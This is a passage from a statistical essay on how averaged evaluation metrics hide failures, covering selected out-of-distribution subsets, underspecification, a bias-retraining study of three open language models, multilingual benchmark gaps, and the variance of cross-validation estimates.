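This arithmetic also limits what the size of a subset can show. Suppose the models disagree about only 5,000 of the 55,000 X-rays, and each of the other 50,000 is either right for every model or wrong for every model. Those 50,000 cases add the same amount to every model's score, so before the probit conversion the correlation on all 55,000 is exactly the correlation on the 5,000. A search for the largest subset with a falling line is therefore likely to include such neutral cases, and even some on which the better models do better, until the correlation rises to −0.3. The chest X-ray results fit this pattern, with the correlation rising from −0.99 at 30,000 cases to −0.83 at 50,000 and about zero at 60,000. They show only that more accurate models tended to have a lower average score on the subset, not that these models did worse on each of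 the 77% of patients in it.

A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy falls. It would be −1 even if accuracy on the subset fell by exactly a tenth of a point for every ten points gained in-distribution, a loss small enough for a hospital to ignore.

The press summary makes a stronger claim than the paper. In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A negative correlation across models is a weaker claim. If both accuracies were normally distributed, then even with a correlation of −0.60, about 30% of the models in the top half in-distribution would also be in the top half on the subset. With a correlation of −0.30, as on the 6% subset of PACS, about 40% would be. Some top-ranked model may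 have come last on some subset, but the published correlations don't establish it. The wording of the paper's main claim also varies. One version of the abstract says that the rising line "is often" an artifact of aggregation, while in the conference version Salaudeen and colleagues write that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

### What the selected cases have in common

A subset on which more accurate models do worse matters most if it matches an operating condition that will recur. In the wildlife photographs, the subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the photographs left out tended to look like the training images, such as a centred bobcat in daylight. The subset plausibly reflects a recurring condition, since a model that relies on daylight colours would gain accuracy on most photographs and lose it at night.

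The chest X-ray collection includes clinical and demographic records, so Salaudeen and colleagues could compare the selected patients with the whole test set. The proportion with no abnormality was almost the same (39% against 38%), so the search did not simply pick out healthy or ill patients. Sex, race and the presence of support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, differed significantly. So did "Pleural Other", a category for less common conditions of the lining around the lungs, at 68% in the subset and 61% overall.

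The 68% can't be a share of all the selected X-rays, because an X-ray with a pleural condition isn't normal, yet 39% and 68% add up to more than 100%. It may be a share of those with a definite entry for that category. Salaudeen and colleagues also state that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and with enlargement of the heart or central chest. But a condition can be more common in the selected subset without better models doing worse on patients with that condition overall. The direct test is to check whether performance on all patients with a pleural condition, selected or not, falls as overall performance rises.

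The other collections had less information to explain the selection. The researchers asked language and vision models to describe how the selected images differed from the training images, and judged the answers inconsistent. That judgment seems right, since the answers included "x-ray or radiographic" for everyday photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. Choosing the images least similar to the training data did not reproduce the negative correlations, so the selected images are not just the most unusual ones.

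### Whether the search could have found the subsets by chance

An optimiser searching for a negative correlation will usually find one when it has 71,433 cases to choose from. The researchers ran several checks.

Random subsets of the same size kept a strong positive correlation (0.84 for 55,000 chest X-rays), so a smaller test set doesn't by itself make the correlation negative. However, random selection would not be expected to produce a negative correlation the way a search for such subsets does.

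Testing on held-out models gives much stronger evidence. The correlation stayed negative in models the search had never used, where it should have vanished if the search had merely exploited accidents in the first group of models. For the chest X-rays, it stayed negative, though weaker, even when the two groups shared no type of architecture. The negative correlation is therefore a property of those images and of this way of training models.

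But the images themselves were not held out. OODSelect returns a list of cases, not a rule for recognising new ones, so it can't show that the same pattern would hold for the next 1,000 infrared photographs. As with the search for weak subgroups in medical images, the remedy is to write down a selection rule and test it on fresh cases. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, but this shows only that the search repeatedly selected the same images.

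The researchers also compared their subsets with the cases that models misclassified most often. For the 1,000 hardest chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.00, presumably because nearly every model got them all wrong. They conclude that OODSelect's subsets reflect spurious correlations rather than general difficulty or uniform label noise. Their case against difficulty is mostly convincing, but hospital 5 is an exception. The rank correlation there was −0.74 among the 2,500 most-misclassified images and +0.26 among the 2,500 that OODSelect chose.

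The check is less convincing for wrong labels. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", a good model will reliably answer "dog" and lose the point, while a poor model will sometimes guess "cat" and gain it. Accuracy on such a case falls as models improve, even though the case isn't among the hardest. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Deconstructing Distributions* that mislabelled cases naturally behave this way, and took steps to remove them.

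Their experiment was a forerunner of OODSelect. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tracked how often the networks correctly classified each image in another collection as overall accuracy rose. To filter out wrong labels, they kept only images that a separate, stronger model classified correctly. From these, they picked the 100 images in each of ten classes on which accuracy fell most as the networks improved. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these 1,000 images fell by about 20 points. The same happened with a type of network that was not used to select the images. Wrong labels are therefore not the only reason better models can do worse, and the drop can be large, at least on a small, carefully chosen set. OODSelect does not filter out wrong labels, so they may account for some of its results.

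Kaplun and colleagues also found that the relation became positive again for networks pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and then trained on CIFAR-10. This is encouraging, but the 1,000 images came from a collection drawn largely from ImageNet, so some of them may have been in the pretraining data. Salaudeen and colleagues got a similar result for vision-language models, which learn from pictures with text, without training them on the task, and found correlations from 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected cases. They warn against interpreting this as robustness, because both sets might be unlike these models' training data, or both might have been in it.

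### Falling lines over a whole test set

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found negative correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy without selecting any test cases. They used the Camelyon17 tissue images, on which Miller and colleagues had found almost no relation between the two. They took ten networks that differed only in the random numbers used to train them, and retrained the last layer of each from ten random starts for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all of the ten networks, the retrained models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy, though in-distribution accuracy varied only over a narrow range.

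Training copies of a model to rely on different features of the image then produced a much wider range of accuracies, which made the trade-off obvious. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy at the old ones up to a point, then fell as accuracy at the old ones kept rising.

Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed this because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only models trained for ten passes, the points spread out vertically and the falling lines disappeared. Fixing the length of training had removed most of the variation that formed the lines, and the networks differed so much in accuracy at the new hospital that pooling them hid the rest. Here the average hides a pattern within groups of models, whereas OODSelect deals with groups of cases.

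They also found, to varying degrees, that models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy in four of five other datasets, using ordinary training methods. Developers commonly decide when to stop training by keeping the version of a model that scores best on held-out in-distribution cases. In these datasets, that rule discarded versions that did better out-of-distribution. The criticism of OODSelect's search applies less here because the test sets are whole. But some of the Camelyon17 models came from a method designed to produce unusual solutions, so their frequency doesn't indicate how often a developer would encounter the trade-off.

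A falling line also doesn't prove that there is a spurious correlation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and many irrelevant inputs can together be enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

In-distribution accuracy can also be uninformative about performance elsewhere without being negatively correlated with it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with nearly the same held-out score. Since the score doesn't distinguish these models, the procedure in effect picks one arbitrarily.

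To detect this, they trained models that were identical except for choices that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, and ran stress tests on them. A stress test can compare scores between subgroups, measure the average score on data that differ in a specific way, or alter individual inputs and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Models with equivalent held-out scores performed differently on these tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The tissue classifiers with 95% accuracy at the old hospitals and 50% to 95% at the new one show how large the differences can be.

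D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the best possible in-distribution model has to use a spurious correlation. The asthma rule is an example of a structural conflict, and retraining with a new seed would not have removed it. If the spread comes from underspecification, a developer can train twenty models, stress-test them and keep the best without giving up in-distribution accuracy. In the cases that Teney and colleagues describe, the developer has to accept lower in-distribution accuracy to get a model that works better on other distributions.

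Averaging can also mislead in stress tests, where D'Amour and colleagues note that a single score on shifted data can hide finer patterns. Salaudeen and colleagues later found such hidden patterns by examining subsets of benchmarks.

### The argument over misspecified benchmarks

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen and three co-authors offer another explanation for the rising line. They argue that many popular benchmarks, built to test whether models can cope with spurious correlations, contain no harmful change in those correlations. Ordinary training then often outperforms methods designed for robustness, and researchers conclude that those methods are unnecessary.

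Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem using photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. Suppose one model uses only the background, while another uses only the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time (an invented figure).

| | Background matches the animal in | Background model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training source | 95% of photographs | 95% | 90% |
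| Benchmark's new source | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| A source with mixed backgrounds | 50% | 50% | 90% |

On the benchmark, the background model wins in both places, so accuracy in one appears to rise with accuracy in the other. The model's failure shows up only in the third source. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states more generally that a benchmark is a reliable test if the non-causal correlation reverses or becomes much weaker in the new data. Benchmarks with a reversal don't show a strong positive correlation between accuracy on the original data and on the new data.

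In the table's benchmark, 7% of the photographs have the wrong background. The background model classifies none of these correctly, while the shape model classifies 90% correctly. OODSelect tries to find this kind of subset. The two arguments are compatible because part of the benchmark may test for the spurious correlation even though the whole benchmark does not.

A correlation that still holds in a new setting is arguably not spurious there in any way that matters. A user who expects the benchmark's mix of backgrounds would make fewer mistakes with the background model. Salaudeen and colleagues answer that training and test data can share a bias, such as the association between certain occupations and one gender, and that the people who don't fit it bear all the errors. I doubt accuracy alone could settle this, since it depends on how much those errors matter and on who will use the model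 and where.

Benchmarks where out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't rise with in-distribution accuracy are a sensible way to compare methods for avoiding spurious correlations, because a test has to contain the problem it tests for. But they can't show how common the problem is, because researchers chose them for having it. The same is true of subsets selected by an optimiser. To find out how often the best in-distribution model is a bad choice, researchers would need to sample new hospitals or camera sites without regard to the result, decide beforehand which operating conditions to separate, and count how often the models' ranking changes.

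## A language-model bias test whose average showed no harm

Developers often retrain a language model to correct one fault, then compare its average score with the old version's. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models to show less gender bias and tested them on nine other subjects, such as race, age and disability. Each model's overall accuracy rose on all nine subjects. But on questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, all three models became less accurate about physical appearance, and one also became less accurate about disability and sexual orientation.

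### Training on gender and testing on other subjects

The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, small models from 2023 and 2024 that anyone can download and retrain. The questions came from *BBQ* (2021), a multiple-choice test of social bias. In one question, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher. The model is asked who is a good preschool teacher and can choose the man, the woman or "not answerable". The ambiguous version gives no more information, so "not answerable" is correct. The unambiguous version adds that the man has more experience and the woman has many bad reviews, so the correct answer is the man. Each subject has equal numbers of ambiguous and unambiguous questions.

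The researchers turned each of 3,847 gender questions into two pairs, with the correct answer and one wrong answer in each. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in a pair by minimising the average of

−log σ(β × [log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

where π(c) and π(r) are the probabilities the model gives to the correct and the rejected answer, π₀ marks the same probabilities before training, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the correct answer gains more probability, relative to its starting point, than the rejected one. The constant β, here 0.1, controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour.

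The researchers used McNemar's test to compare each model before and after training. The test uses only the questions whose result changed. If b answers went from wrong to right and c went from right to wrong, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The researchers used an exact test when fewer than 10 answers changed and applied a small correction when 10 to 25 changed.

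### Results with the two kinds of question separated

Accuracy on the nine subjects rose by an average of 13.0 percentage points in Mistral, 5.9 in Llama and 3.6 in Qwen when both kinds of question were pooled. All 27 increases were statistically significant, so a developer who saw only these figures would conclude that the gender training had helped on every subject in all three models. The table separates the two kinds of question for the three subjects where the researchers found harm.

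| Subject | Model | Change on ambiguous questions | Change on unambiguous questions | Pooled change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | Mistral | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 |
| Physical appearance | Llama | −14.3 | +20.3 | +3.0 |
| Physical appearance | Qwen | −2.4 | +8.8 | +3.2 |
| Disability | Mistral | +2.2 | +26.7 | +14.5 |
| Disability | Llama | −4.0 | +9.1 | +2.6 |
| Disability | Qwen | +4.2 | +4.9 | +4.6 |
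| Sexual orientation | Mistral | −0.2 | +33.2 | +15.9 |
| Sexual orientation | Llama | −5.6 | +12.6 | +3.6 |
| Sexual orientation | Qwen | −0.2 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

The falls for physical appearance are significant in all three models (p < 0.001 in each). The paper's abstract lists disability and sexual orientation alongside physical appearance, but the evidence for those two comes from Llama alone (p = 0.011 and p = 0.003). In the other two models, accuracy on ambiguous questions about disability rose significantly.

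The paper lists Qwen's change in accuracy on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation as −2.1 points, but this appears to be an error from mixing up rows. The listed starting accuracy of 96.3% doesn't fit the pooled figures and those for unambiguous questions, which imply a starting accuracy of 94.4% and a fall of only 0.2 points. The reported p-value of 1.00 also fits the smaller fall.

### How the falls disappeared from the average

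Since half of the questions are ambiguous, the pooled change is close to the simple average of the changes on ambiguous and unambiguous questions. For Llama on physical appearance, that is 0.5 × (−14.3) + 0.5 × 20.3 = +3.0. If training had not changed the results on unambiguous questions, the pooled figure would have been −7.2, half the fall on ambiguous questions but still visible. The fall disappeared from the pooled figure because a larger gain on the unambiguous questions offset it.

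Mistral's pooled figure is slightly lower than this calculation gives because the published percentages leave out invalid replies, and before training the model often failed to reply with a single letter. On ambiguous questions about physical appearance, it gave 757 valid replies out of 788 before training and 787 afterwards. If invalid replies counted as wrong, its accuracy on these questions would have fallen by 7.6 points instead of 11.0.

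Averaging across subjects hides the drops in accuracy even when the ambiguous questions are scored separately. The researchers report an average gain of 3.7 points for Llama on ambiguous questions, but that average includes the gender questions, some of which were used for training. Without gender, the average gain is 0.3 points. Llama's accuracy rose in five of the nine remaining subjects, by a total of 27.5 points, and fell in the other four, by a total of 24.8, so the changes almost cancelled out.

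### Masking or Simpson's paradox

Paraschou and colleagues call their result an example of Simpson's paradox, which they describe as aggregate relationships that reverse or disappear when the data are split by context. The result is masking rather than a strict reversal, because accuracy on physical appearance fell only on the ambiguous questions. In a strict reversal, accuracy would have fallen on both kinds of question while the total rose.

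The label matters because, in a strict reversal, the pooled gain would come only from a change in the proportions of the two kinds of question. Here, the gain is real for a user who asks equal numbers of ambiguous and unambiguous questions. On physical appearance, Llama's average would fall if more than about 59% of the questions were ambiguous. The threshold is about 70% for Mistral and 78% for Qwen. BBQ's even split is a design choice, not an estimate of how often real users ask for a judgement that the facts can't support.

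### How strong the evidence of harm is

Both wrong answers to an ambiguous question name a person, so lower accuracy means that the model more often picked someone without evidence. Accuracy doesn't show how often that person fit the stereotype, and Paraschou and colleagues don't report this separately.

The models may have become more likely to answer any question. Before training, Mistral was right on only 47% of unambiguous questions about physical appearance, and the researchers suspect that the models were too cautious to answer. A quarter of the training pairs rewarded naming the right person over "not answerable". A greater tendency to answer can't be the whole explanation, because "not answerable" was the preferred answer in half of the pairs, and all three models improved on ambiguous questions about gender. A control model, trained in the same format on questions unrelated to bias,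 would have helped show whether the gender content or the format caused the falls. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two.

The p-values also overstate the evidence. McNemar's test treats the questions as independent, but BBQ's questions come from about 25 templates per subject. Physical appearance has about 32 ambiguous questions per template, so failing on four templates could account for Llama's entire net loss of 113 correct answers there. A single template could account for its net loss of 31 on disability. A Bonferroni correction for 27 comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.002, which neither of Llama's other two falls would meet. The result for physical appearance is more convincing because it recurs in three models, though all three answered questions from the same templates.

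### A weak language in an average of 131

An average can also hide a weakness simply because strong results outnumber weak ones. For *Global PIQA* (2025), researchers wrote 103 everyday reasoning questions in English, such as ones about the properties of objects, and translated them into 130 other language varieties. A language model made the first translations and native speakers corrected them. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

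Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, averaged more than 90%. It scored 100% in English but 32% in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language. Ekpeye is one of 131 language varieties, so the 68-point gap lowers the average by only about half a point. No model scored above 37% in Idoma, 60% in Isoko or 66% in Urhobo, three other Nigerian languages. Together, the four languages would lower a model's average by less than two points if it matched the best score in each.

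The Ekpeye test had only 101 questions because the language lacks words for the compass directions needed for two others. The 95% interval for Gemini's score is about 23% to 41%, so Gemini may have done no better than guessing. The researchers did not measure how native speakers would score on the translated questions, some of which may be unclear. But native speakers had to change an average of 274 characters per question in the machine translation into Ekpeye, compared with 25 across all languages. This also suggests that models know little of the language.

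A high average safety score can hide a weakness on one type of request. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average safety score of 73.2% across ten types of request. The six best models all averaged above 83%, but none responded safely to more than half of the requests involving privacy and impersonation.

### The case for single scores and what to report beside them

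A buyer comparing twenty models can't easily weigh 131 scores for each, but can use a single score to rank them and track progress. A single score is also less noisy. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) gives 95% intervals of about ±6 to 8 points for categories of 159 and 183 items, so a five-point difference between two such categories could easily be due to chance.

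Pooling can also reveal a problem that is too small to establish in any one category. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a model gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts and between five and eight in each of five other languages. Tagalog had five, and its difference from English just misses significance at the 5% level. The five languages together had 35 unsafe responses in 375, which differs clearly from English if we treat the repeated prompts as independent. This result required pooling the other languages but keeping English separate, so a few pooled scores can be more useful than one score or dozens.

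A single safety score may lose little information if the same mechanism controls a model's behaviour across categories. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyses 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages, and concludes that models refuse different types of harmful request mainly through a shared mechanism. But 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data, so testers can't assume they know in which language a model will be weak.

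The gap between languages has also narrowed in newer models. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), 13 models from 2025 and 2026 gave unsafe responses to 24.5% of prompts in languages with little training data and 22.2% in those with plenty, a difference that was not significant. For leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the difference was at most one percentage point. These results concern refusing harmful requests, while Global PIQA tests whether a model can understand a question and reason about it, so a model could pass the first test in a language and fail the second.

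A ranking by a single score also depends on the mix of topics. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of model pairs ranked in the opposite order on science questions than on questions about art and sports. A report should therefore state how it weights the categories and give a separate score for each category that matters to users, with the number of test cases and a confidence interval. If single categories have too few test cases for a reliable score, the report can combine them into broader groups. For example, Gemma 4 31B, the best openly available model in Global PIQA's tests, averaged 82.4% overall but 60.5% in the languages of sub-Saharan Africa, a figure based on well over a thousand answers.

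Comparing one of these categories with the total understates how much it differs from the others, because the total includes it. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives Gemini 2.5 Flash a safety score of 0.65 in English and 0.53 in all four languages tested. English prompts are a quarter of the total, so the other three languages must average about 0.49. The gap between English and the other languages is therefore 0.16, a third larger than the published difference of 0.12.

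Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, recommend reporting a measure of how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's parts alongside its accuracy. Readers can then see that an average may be unrepresentative, but they still need the separate scores to find the weak part. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) discusses small area estimation, a branch of survey statistics that can make a small category's estimate more stable by using information from other categories. This smoothing may make a category with unusually poor results look more ordinary than it is, so reports should also include the unsmoothed figures.

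For a retrained model, the report should also count the answers that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, separately for questions the model should answer and questions it should decline to answer. McNemar's test already requires these counts. They would have shown that at least 113 of Llama's answers to ambiguous questions on physical appearance were right before the gender training and wrong after it.

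## What cross-validation estimates, in simulated experiments

A researcher with records from only 100 patients can't easily spare some for a test set. Setting aside 20 shrinks the training set, and an error rate from 20 patients is very uncertain. Cross-validation avoids this by using every case for both training and testing, while never testing a model on a case it trained on. It produces a single aggregate score, usually with a confidence interval. In simulations, researchers generate the data and so know the true error. These experiments show that the interval is often too narrow, and that the score can be a poor guide to the error of the particular model the researcher ends up with.

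### The procedure

With 100 cases and ten folds, k-fold cross-validation works like this:

1. Divide the cases at random into ten folds of ten.
2. Train a model on the 90 cases outside the first fold, and record its error on each of the ten cases inside it.
3. Do the same for each of the other nine folds, training a new model each time. Every case now has one error, from a model that did not train on it.
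4. Average the 100 errors.

The error can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, or the squared difference between prediction and outcome. If there are as many folds as cases, each fold holds one case and the procedure is called leave-one-out cross-validation.

The researcher then usually trains a final model on all 100 cases and reports the ten models' average error as the final model's error, although the final model itself has not been tested. Each of the ten models was trained on only 90 cases, so they tend to be slightly worse than the final model, and their average error tends to be slightly too high as an estimate. In one simulation in *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2022), the true error averaged 39.1% and the cross-validation estimate averaged 39.6%. Using more folds reduces this bias.

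### The final model's error and the average error

A cross-validation score could estimate either the final model's error on new cases from the same population or the average error of all the models that the same procedure would produce from other training sets of the same size. These differ because some training sets happen to produce better models than others. A hospital about to use a model needs to know that model's error, while a researcher comparing training methods may prefer the average.

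Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error better than it estimates the final model's own error. Ordinary linear regression predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of the inputs, with the weights that minimise squared error on the training data. The proof assumes that the true relation is also a weighted sum of the inputs, plus normally distributed noise with the same variance for every case.

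The final model's error on new cases is then the noise variance plus an amount that depends on how far its weights are from the true ones. For fixed inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of that distance, and therefore of the final model's error. Adding the same weighted sum of inputs to every outcome shifts the true weights and all the fitted weights by the same amount, and leaves every held-out error unchanged. The estimate therefore depends only on the residuals, which are the differences between the outcomes and the final model's predictions. A classical result in regression theory is that these residuals are independent of the fitted weights.

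As a result, if two researchers had datasets with the same inputs but separately drawn outcomes, the first would learn as much about her model's error from the second's cross-validation result as from her own.

The inputs still weakly link the cross-validation estimate to the final model's error, since some sets of inputs lead to better models than others. With 100 cases, 20 independent normal inputs and a noise variance of 1, the formulas in the proofs give an average error of about 1.25. The final model's error has a standard deviation of 0.09 across training sets, but differences in the inputs alone would produce a standard deviation of only 0.01. The correlation between the estimate and the final model's error therefore can't exceed about 0.11.

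The same argument applies to a single split into training and test cases if the researcher then retrains the model on all the cases. It does not apply to other kinds of model. In simulations, the correlation between the estimate and the final model's error was small for logistic regression, though higher than for linear regression, and weak with regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero. The distinction matters less if the number of inputs stays fixed while the number of cases grows, because the gap between the two quantities then shrinks faster than the uncertainty of the estimate. It matters most when there are many inputs relative to the number of cases, which is common in medical research.

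### Why the usual confidence interval is too narrow

The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the individual errors divided by the square root of their number. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the average. This interval would be right if the errors were independent, but errors from cross-validation are dependent. Two cases in the same fold get their predictions from the same model, so a bad model raises both errors. Two cases in different folds get their predictions from different models, but with 100 cases and ten folds, those models share 80 of their 90 training cases. Each case also helped to train the model that predicted the other.

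For n cases in folds of m, the variance of the average is

[a₁ + (m − 1)a₂ + (n − m)a₃] / n

where a₁ is the variance of one error, a₂ is the covariance of two errors in the same fold and a₃ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. The usual formula assumes that a₂ and a₃ are zero. They are typically positive.

Bates and colleagues simulated data sets of 90 cases, each with 1,000 inputs, only four of which affected the outcome. The best possible classifier would have been wrong 20% of the time. Cross-validation's 90% intervals missed the true error in 31% of the simulations instead of the intended 10%. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be 1.6 times as wide. A correlation of 0.018 between every pair of errors would be enough to cause this, because each error would be correlated with 89 others.

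Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no unbiased estimator of this variance exists for a single run of k-fold cross-validation, so an estimate that adds in the covariances will still be biased. The difficulty is easiest to see for estimators that average products of errors. In a single run, an error can be multiplied by itself, by another error from its own fold, or by one from a different fold. The expected values of these products are a₁ + μ², a₂ + μ² and a₃ + μ², where μ is the expected error, so there are three averages for four unknowns. The only combination with the right amounts of a₁, a₂ and a₃ also contains μ², which cannot be subtracted without bias using a single run. The theorem does not rule out a slightly biased estimator, or a procedure that uses more than one run.

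### Nested cross-validation and its cost

Bates and colleagues take the second route. Their nested cross-validation measures how far a cross-validation estimate typically falls from the truth:

1. Set one of the ten folds aside and run cross-validation on the other nine.
2. Train a model on all nine folds and measure its average error on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two results.
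4. Estimate how much of that squared difference comes from the small size of the outside fold, by dividing the variance of its errors by the number of cases in it.
5. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions into folds. Average the results of steps 3 and 4, and subtract the second average from the first.

Subtracting the outside fold's sampling variance from the average squared difference leaves an estimate of the mean squared error of cross-validation, and the square root of this estimate replaces the usual standard error. In an invented example, a classifier with a 40% error rate is cross-validated on 90 cases in folds of nine. The squared difference averages 0.0337 and the outside fold's sampling variance is 0.24/9 = 0.0267, which leaves 0.0070. The inner runs used only nine tenths of the data, so the researchers multiply by 0.9, which gives 0.0063 and a standard error of about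 0.079. The usual formula would give 0.052.

The table shows how often 90% intervals missed the final model's own error. In the simulations with 500 or 1,000 inputs, only four inputs affected the outcome. For the last four rows, the researchers drew small samples from large real datasets and used the remaining cases to find the true error.

| Prediction task | Cases | Inputs | Misses, usual interval | Misses, nested | Width of nested interval relative to usual |
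|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated classes, best possible error 33% | 100 | 20 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Simulated classes, best possible error 23% | 100 | 20 | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
| Simulated classes | 90 | 1,000 | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Simulated classes | 200 | 1,000 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Simulated classes, correlated inputs | 90 | 1,000 | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |
| Simulated numerical outcome | 50 | 500 | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
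| Simulated numerical outcome | 100 | 500 | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |
| Crime rates of US communities | 50 | 99 | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Crime rates of US communities | 100 | 99 | 17% | 9% | 1.46 |
| Corn or oats, from crop measurements | 50 | 174 | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |
| Corn or oats, from crop measurements | 100 | 174 | 12% | 9% | 1.52 |

Nested intervals had miss rates much closer to the intended 10%, though they were still somewhat too narrow in several of the smallest samples and too wide elsewhere. The usual intervals missed the average error about as often as they missed the final model's error, so they are unreliable even for the average error, which is easier to estimate. A simple 80:20 split did not solve the problem either. For the crime data with 50 cases, its intervals were 1.77 times as wide as the usual ones but still missed 34% of the time, presumably because only ten cases were left for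 testing.

The researchers built intervals for the final model's error, even though they had proved that cross-validation hardly tracks it. They chose this target because they could estimate the squared error for it and did not know how to do so for the average error. An interval can still cover the final model's error at the right rate if it is wide enough to allow for the variation that cross-validation misses.

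Nested cross-validation requires about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. In the example with 90 cases and 1,000 inputs, that took about ten seconds on a personal computer. For a model that takes an hour to train, ten-fold cross-validation would take ten hours and the nested version more than a year. More data can also fix the usual intervals, which had poor coverage for ordinary regression with 20 inputs until there were about 400 cases.

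### The two roles of each case, and the number of folds

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, explain the missing variance by following what each case contributes. A case affects the score once when a model is tested on it, and again through the models that it helps to train. In large samples, the variance of the k-fold score is approximately

(σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ) / n

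where σ_V² is the variance of a case's influence in testing, σ_T² is the variance of its influence in training, and γ is the covariance between the two influences. The usual formula includes only σ_V². The paper's full identity is exact for any sample size. It adds terms for the joint effects of two or more cases, which can be large when a prediction rests on only a few training cases.

The two training terms vanish in large samples if the test uses the same smooth measure of error that training minimised. The usual formula is then approximately right, for example when standard logistic regression is scored by its training loss. It is generally wrong for other measures, such as the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The argument also fails for the AUC, which is not a smooth loss on one case because it depends on the order of two predictions.

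O'Connell and Speiser show theoretically that, to a first approximation, the variance of the cross-validation estimate does not depend on the number of folds. Whatever the number, every case is tested once and has the same total weight in training, so the covariances add up to the same amount. Under further conditions that they consider typical but do not claim are universal, leave-one-out has the lowest variance. Textbooks, by contrast, often say that leave-one-out has a high variance because its training sets overlap almost completely.

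The number of folds can have little effect on the variance of cross-validation. For a model that always predicts the average outcome in its training set, with 100 normally distributed outcomes and squared error, their formulas give a variance less than 1% higher for ten-fold cross-validation than for leave-one-out, and about 11% higher for two-fold than for leave-one-out.

How the researcher chooses the test cases matters more. Instead of dividing the data into ten folds, a researcher could draw ten separate random splits, each with 90% of the cases for training and 10% for testing. On average, about 35% of the cases would never appear in a test set, while others would appear several times. If the training terms are negligible, the formula for this design gives 1.9 times the variance of ten-fold cross-validation for the same number of fits.

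Repeating k-fold cross-validation with new random folds reduces only the variation that comes from how the data are divided, which is usually the smaller part of the total. It does not reduce the variation that comes from which cases were sampled, so a narrow spread across 100 repetitions on one dataset is poor evidence that the score is accurate.

### Intervals for the difference between two models

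Researchers often use cross-validation to decide which of two models is better. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2025) shows that a confidence interval can be valid for each model's error but invalid for the difference between the two errors. The intervals are for the average error of the k models fitted during cross-validation. An earlier theorem guarantees that such intervals are valid in large samples if the procedure is stable enough.

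The condition is that

r = n·γ / σ²

must approach zero as the number n of training cases grows. Here γ measures how much the error on a test case, relative to the average over all test cases, changes when the researcher replaces one training case. (It is unrelated to the covariance in the previous formula.) The denominator σ² is the variance of the expected error from one test case to another. For a comparison, both refer to the difference between the two models' errors.

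The example is the Lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty that shrinks the weights and sets some to exactly zero. For a single Lasso model, σ² approaches a constant and γ falls quickly enough for r to approach zero. But when two Lasso models have penalties that differ by a small fixed amount, their predictions become almost identical as n grows, so σ² falls at least as fast as 1/n². Meanwhile, γ falls no faster than 1/n^2.5, because replacing one training case can still change which weights are zero. More data therefore makes the problem worse, since r grows at least as fast as the square root of n.

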